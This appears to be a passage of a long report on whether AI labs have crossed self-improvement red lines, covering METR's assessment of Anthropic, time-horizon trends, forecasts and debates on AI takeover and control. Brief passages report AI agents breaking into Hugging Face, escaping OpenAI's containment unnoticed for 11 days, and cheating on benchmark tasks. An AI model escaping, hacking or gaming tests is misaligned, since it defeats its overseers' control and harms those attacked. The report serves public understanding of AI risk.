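OpenAI's Critical level is much further away. With Anthropic's 9-fold baseline, six months at five times the normal pace would bring two and a half years of progress, or a 243-fold increase. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's test detected it. The post also argues that OpenAI has not defined "several months" or a generation precisely enough to measure, and notes that self-improvement was the only category in which no outsider evaluated GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt once models can complete tasks that take people two months with a 50% success rate.

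The objection about lateness is strong against the fivefold test but weaker against the test for a superhuman research scientist, since a company might recognise one before it had worked for months. OpenAI may also change both tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

OpenAI would halt development if a model reached Critical, as it would for biological weapons, but Anthropic's threshold does not by itself require a halt. It calls for measures such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that reaches the threshold.

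### How the feedback speeds up or fades

The feedback starts when a model writes code and runs experiments for a company's researchers, who find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, and the company gives it more of the research to do. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It is a modern form of I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion," and its speed is still uncertain.

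Much depends on the returns to research effort, or how quickly discoveries get harder to make. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. It shows what happens next if each doubling needs more research than the last. All the numbers are invented.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
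|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | Just under 4 years |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | About 113 years |

Progress explodes in the first row and nearly stops in the last, only because research gets harder more slowly than AI gets better at it in the first row and more quickly in the last. Nobody has a good estimate of how these two rates compare in AI research, and their ratio could change as researchers use up the easy discoveries.

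Computing power is another limit, because a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. METR (2026) published an analysis by one of its researchers that helps to show how much this matters. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job and the other half goes no faster, a standard economic model puts the gain per researcher at the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If labour then accounts for 55% of what drives progress and computing power for 45%, progress speeds up by:

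2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

This is why Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling productivity. Even 1.8 could be too high, since AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

Better models can also increase the supply of computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that they earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. The leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. This loop is slower than the research loop because companies have to build data centres and wait for chips.

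The last limit is the work that AI cannot do. If AI makes 80% of the work go ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, then:

speed of the whole = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 3.6

The 20% of the work that AI doesn't do now takes up 71% of the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work overall would go only five times faster. To reach OpenAI's Critical pace in practice, AI would have to take over some of the remaining fifth. But to double the overall speed, AI only has to do its 80% about 2.7 times faster. A very good assistant could therefore be enough to cross Anthropic's line, while crossing OpenAI's requires something close to a replacement for the researchers.

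The remaining fifth probably includes a lot of judgement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 15 of them distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research. They often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

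### What METR found at Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic made a weak case that it was well short of this line. In its February risk report, the company concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. The report drew on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

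METR then got much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

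METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on it before and after October 2025.

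| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

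The 1.4 in the third row fits poorly with the headline figure. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to such tests than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check. If AI takes over more of the research, the estimate could also soon be too low.

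METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, and less by working on its own.

Employees' own estimates were much more dramatic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had warned in its own earlier survey that people count the extra tasks they do only because AI makes them quick, and that those tasks may add little to the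 research.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages, but left METR free to give its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the acceleration is real, so is that danger, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

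Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is so close to 2, given the uncertainty in these numbers, that the public statement was accurate but misleading.

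METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The review agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that date was low.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

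On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version of the filing with two earlier ones. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

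The day before that last filing, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers. These judgments about a single model are compatible with the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading.

METR's numbers suggest why observation alone might not have been enough. Suppose that progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the rate it would expect without AI:

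2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

That is short of a doubling. If progress is three times as fast, the top of the range that METR would find unsurprising, the same calculation gives about 2.1, which is over the line. This is a rough reading of a percentage that METR calls a guess, and people with more knowledge disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

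Counting expectations makes sense for this danger because test scores reflect research that a company did months earlier. A company that waits for scores to prove a doubling may be well past the line by the time it acts. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing.

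The announcement is also harder to interpret because the company was about to sell shares. A company in that position has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, but investors may hear "our research is accelerating" as good news. METR's assessment, published five days before the filing, is better evidence than the filing because METR had no shares to sell.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, on how much work it gives to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal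 is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't show that OpenAI's research now goes four times as fast, because agents can spend a day on something that fails or on an experiment nobody would have run by hand. The figure also doesn't measure the time between generations of models, which is what OpenAI's fivefold test measures.

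It is more informative about the lower level. If each researcher has the equivalent of three agents that can do a few days' skilled work from clear instructions, that sounds a lot like the assistant OpenAI describes under High. The main doubt is whether an "intern" that needs well-defined tasks is as useful as a strong mid-career engineer, who can often work out what the task should be.

### Why researchers split over a red line here

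Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it.

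Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside these companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who expect automated research are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit from impressing investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that people who raise the subject risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

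The researchers agreed much less about what to do. Field and colleagues used "red line" more broadly than usual, to mean any limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and participants were still divided on whether to have one for AI research. One participant argued that a crude rule can be trustworthy, but others doubted that anyone could check whether companies were obeying a red line on AI research. The research happens on a company's own computers, and one company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

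They also disagreed about timing. A line drawn too late is useless, but one company researcher thought that AI might reach any near-term threshold without it being "that big of a deal", and that a ban would then have blocked progress for nothing. Anthropic's experience partly supports this view. The company announced that it had met its threshold, and no disaster followed within weeks. But if the worry is that acceleration feeds on itself, the first month would probably be quiet whether or not the worry is justified.

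Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on release expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, which makes such reports more valuable. The redactions at Anthropic suggest that this approach has limits too, because METR had access that no outsider had had before, and the public still can't see most of what persuaded it.

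The study presents the arguments well but is a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. Its sample was small and not random, and seven participants were recruited from the published literature on topics such as self-improvement. One author coded the interviews alone, and the AI model Claude classified people's positions for the charts.

### Whether anyone has crossed the line

| Line | Crossed by early December 2026? |
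|---|---|
| OpenAI's High: as useful as a strong engineer assisting every researcher | Probably |
| Anthropic's acceleration test: a doubling, observed or expected | Yes, by expectation |
| Anthropic's replacement test: AI could do the work of all its researchers | No |
| Beijing statement: AI able to improve itself without human approval and help | Probably not, for the most capable models |
| OpenAI's Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or fivefold speed for months | Almost certainly not |

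One company has crossed the line by Anthropic's definition, which counts a doubling that the company expects but that may not have happened yet. The chance that it has already happened is close to even, perhaps slightly lower because some of the recent speed-up came from people.

The Beijing line is harder to apply. Anthropic's researchers approve and direct the work, and McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. A very literal reading might still cover existing systems, since one that can run a short training job on a copy of itself has improved itself a little. The scientists in Beijing presumably meant larger improvements than that.

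OpenAI's Critical level would take a much bigger change. Even the top of METR's range for Anthropic is well short of fivefold, and OpenAI doesn't expect to have an automated researcher until 2028. So a company will probably pass Anthropic's line long before OpenAI's, while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

Anthropic's threshold therefore works best as a warning line for the loop that people fear, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research without them. One doubling could be the start of that loop, or it could be a single gain from better coding tools that would level off once the remaining human work became the bottleneck. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion. The clearest sign of the loop would be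 progress that speeds up again over the next year while people do a shrinking share of the research.

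## How near the point of no return is

In the autumn of 2026, several people who build or study AI warned that humanity could soon lose control of it, in some cases within a year. Such warnings often combine three claims: superintelligence is near, people couldn't control it, and nobody would notice when it became too late to act. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, superintelligence could arrive next year and be controllable. Most of the available numbers are about how near superintelligence is.

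### The length of task a model can complete

The most widely used trend comes from METR. It tracks an AI agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

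A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents are typically several times faster. The agent has an even chance of success across such tasks as a group, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

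In early 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 gave a shorter doubling time of 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours, in spring 2026.

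A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work. It is ten times as long as a 16-hour task, so going from 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings. The table's starting point is April 2026.

| Doubling time | Time to go from 16 to 160 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 104 days (low end of METR's range) | 11 months | March 2027 |
| 129 days (METR's fit since 2023) | 14 months | June 2027 |
| 158 days (high end of METR's range) | 17 months | September 2027 |
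| 7 months (trend from 2019 to early 2025) | 23 months | March 2028 |

Some people expect the trend to steepen. According to Todd, they reason that an agent that can plan and correct errors well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't automatically plan and guide a project with a million lines of code.

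### Why the trend may mislead

METR has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough. Todd notes that the longest task in its set took 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also inflates the results. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and it matters more for dating a milestone. If the true horizon in April was 7 hours instead of 16, reaching 160 hours would take only about five months longer. (One possible bias could change the doubling time: METR may have hired stronger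 people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.)

Extrapolating also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth therefore came easily. This affects the recent trend less, because the best models have had time horizons above 30 minutes since early 2025, and difficulty rises fairly steadily from there.

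A bigger problem is the kind of task METR uses. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all the tasks automatically, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that few carry a penalty for mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that 50% success is a low standard and that software development isn't general intelligence. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

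METR's new results, published on 20 November, include *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

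### How agents do on real research

Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines research tasks that staff at Google and OpenAI gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure Naam had already raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR's horizon at 80% success was 4 hours for Mythos Preview, and extrapolations to newer models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

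A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's current rate. If agents were improving as fast at real work as on METR's tasks, their performance on real work would be less than two years behind. Naam argues that they aren't improving that fast, because OpenAI's figure at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones, so the length of task agents could complete at that level of reliability grew roughly twofold or more in seven months. METR's fit would predict about a threefold increase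 over that period. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

These findings are compatible if agents are finishing more long tasks but still failing many short ones. Researchers can tolerate these failures as long as they check the results. A research loop without people would need agents that either fail much less often or dependably catch their own mistakes. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

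The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR also compared agents with people by cost. The test used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% gain in speed takes $2,500 of human labour. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. On budgets above $3,300, people achieved more for the money than any of the models. Stronger models have come out since this test in the summer, but the results fit METR's earlier observation that agents are good at cheap, easy improvements and fall behind as the problem gets harder.

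### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The best-known forecasts of superintelligence come from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The forecasts use several milestones. An *automated coder* is AI that writes software so well that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually every task, which is close to superintelligence.

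The table's December 2025 entries come from Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the April entries from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August and November entries from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and AI research in 2027 |
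| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 (the model's central dates) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The rows mix milestones and forecasters, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the dates clearly moved back by years and then forward again within twelve months. The forecasts no longer rely mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that extrapolating them has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

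The biggest reason for the November change was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. The group then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use the same information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

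A true speed-up of only 1.3 times would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that gain, AI alone made progress about 1.24 times as fast. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so this figure would give forecasters little reason to bring their dates forward. A result that looked very unlikely in advance gives some reason both to change the model and to doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz takes a position of this kind in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

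Surveys of researchers gave much later dates, but the large ones are now old. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas the same question had produced 2060 a year earlier. This forecast is a poor guide to what the same people would say now, because it moved 13 years in one year and predates all the models discussed here.

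### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast and others too slow. Some of the fast ones came from people who said at the time that they were unsure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and concluded in August that it hadn't happened. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 produced forecasts that were too slow. About half of its 169 participants were "superforecasters" with an excellent record on other questions.

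| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025 | About 2 hours and 17 minutes | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: AI does coding tasks that take people months by late 2026 | METR measured up to about 16 hours; Todd extrapolates to 30–40 | Too fast |
| Todd, spring 2026: Mythos Preview at about 6 hours for 80% success | 4 hours | Slightly too fast |
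| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on time | About right |
| 2022 tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (AI experts) chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: a problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes more than two decades away | AI solved one in September 2026 | Far too slow |

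Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) covers the research intern. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about ninety years. Common Dreams reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

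Forecasters expected too much of AI on long practical jobs and far too little in mathematics. A likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, whereas a choice of research direction can't be judged for months. Still, finding a proof that people had missed for generations takes some judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, which is the ability sceptics most often say AI lacks. Such a proof is better evidence that AI can far exceed people at some intellectual work than that it will soon do so at all of it.

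### Warnings from insiders and senior scientists

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In a related post, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies worked harder on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). After METR's report in November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

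Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year will have great consequences. Common Dreams, which quotes the post, also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%.

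These statements predict different things. Coxon's accusation contains no date. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Hinton said legislators have a year to act, and disaster could come much later. Taking over the internet, as Amodei described it, would be terrible but possibly reversible. Only Christiano warned of a possible takeover within about a year.

People inside AI companies know more than outsiders, above all about what unreleased models can do. They had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and METR largely confirmed this. But they know less about how the rest of the world would respond to superintelligence, and their probabilities of extinction aren't measurements. According to MIRI, Hinton has said both that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments and that the risk is really more than 50%.

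The speakers' interests also affect how much weight their claims deserve. Wang runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and saying that superintelligence is arriving helps to sell its work. Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who reanalysed METR's time horizons, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Amodei leads a company that has just sold shares. Coxon's warning is harder to attribute to self-interest because it came with a resignation. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he can speak freely but no longer sees unreleased models. Public resignations also overrepresent people who are worried, because those who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it.

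Testimony like Hubinger's is hard to dismiss, even when heavily discounted. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit that British nuclear regulators set for a plant. If Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the risk, which everybody bears, is still ten times that limit.

Other scientists disagree with the premise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger is the people who control the technology.

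### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, gave the fullest version of the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to take about as long to spread. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is the slowest. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

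"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A system gets power only if people give it access, money and authority, which they can refuse or take back. On this view, control doesn't depend on giving AI the right goals, because companies can rely on ordinary engineering methods such as minimal permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs.

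Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Kapoor told reporters in November that he wasn't surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks. Faster, Please! argues that a record on METR's tasks won't by itself persuade companies to give AI work they aren't sure they can trust it with. Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that this camp prefers market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. Markets are a useful check, but they're hard to interpret here. High share prices for AI companies are compatible with AI being a very profitable ordinary technology, and investors have little reason to price in an event after which their money would be worthless.

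The evidence on adoption is mixed. OpenAI says that over a billion people and 2.5 million businesses use its products. That is much faster adoption than electricity had. But most of those people still read the answers and decide for themselves, so the number of users doesn't measure how much authority AI has.

The argument from slow adoption does not cover the most important case, the use of AI to speed up AI research. Only a handful of companies have to adopt AI for that to happen, and they are doing so very quickly. Hospitals and law firms could take twenty years to reorganise without delaying it. In June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation did less work than its people, but by mid-August they did about three times as much. The median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

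Physical limits are a stronger objection, since they apply inside AI companies as well. Isshiki attributes the later dates given in December 2025 to shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres, which the AI Futures Project's older model had largely left out. These limits remain, and a superintelligence would also have to wait for factories to be built and experiments to run before it could change much in the physical world. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, says an "enormous inertia" will delay complete social change. But a system might not need to change much of the physical world to get beyond people's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked entirely through computers.

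That incident also bears on what Narayanan and Kapoor say about control. The failure of OpenAI's ordinary precautions counts against their view, but the failures were mostly mundane, and better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented the breach. The two sides really disagree about whether such methods would keep working against a system much more capable than its guards, and evidence from today's models can't settle that.

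### Whether people could control it

How near superintelligence is and whether people could control it are separate questions, and many experts are confident about only one of them. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause extinction, but was much less sure when it would arrive. In late 2024 it wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, disagrees with the dates in *AI 2027* but says experts broadly agree that AI could be the last technology people build if they don't solve the safety problem, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*.

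Respondents to the broader surveys were more doubtful. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters' error about the mathematical olympiad is a reason to trust them less on how fast AI will progress, but it doesn't show they were wrong about control of AI.

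Whether developers can control advanced AI depends partly on when it arrives, because research on control takes time. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If one arrived in 2027, its developers would have to rely on roughly the methods they have now, which failed to stop several models from attacking real companies this year. By 2040 they might have much better methods. So anyone who comes to expect such an AI sooner should also become more pessimistic about controlling it.

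### Losing control gradually

Barez thinks the real problem is that people gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, so there may be no AI takeover to prevent. Someone who now asks an AI to write an email might later let it decide what to write and send.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument more fully. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and obey. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies need people less, and people have less leverage over them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, since a company that keeps slower, more expensive human workers loses business to one that doesn't. This can happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone or is superintelligent.

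So it could be a mistake to relax even if superintelligence is far off. But a gradual loss of control gives people many chances to change course, and they have reversed other harmful trends, such as the use of leaded petrol. It becomes irreversible only if going back gets too difficult or damaging, for instance because nobody still has the skills or because a country that tried it would fall behind its rivals. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge results, and agents rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026. A sharp rise in such planning by agents would be a better sign of gradual loss of control than any benchmark score.

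### Whether the moment would go unnoticed

The idea that superintelligence would arrive without any alarm looks weaker than it did in 2017. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic this year, OpenAI now publishes figures on its own acceleration, and newspapers report the warnings within hours.

Outsiders still depend on what companies choose to show them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. A developer could have a much more capable system for months before anyone else knew. The developer's own staff may not know much more, since OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had got out in July.

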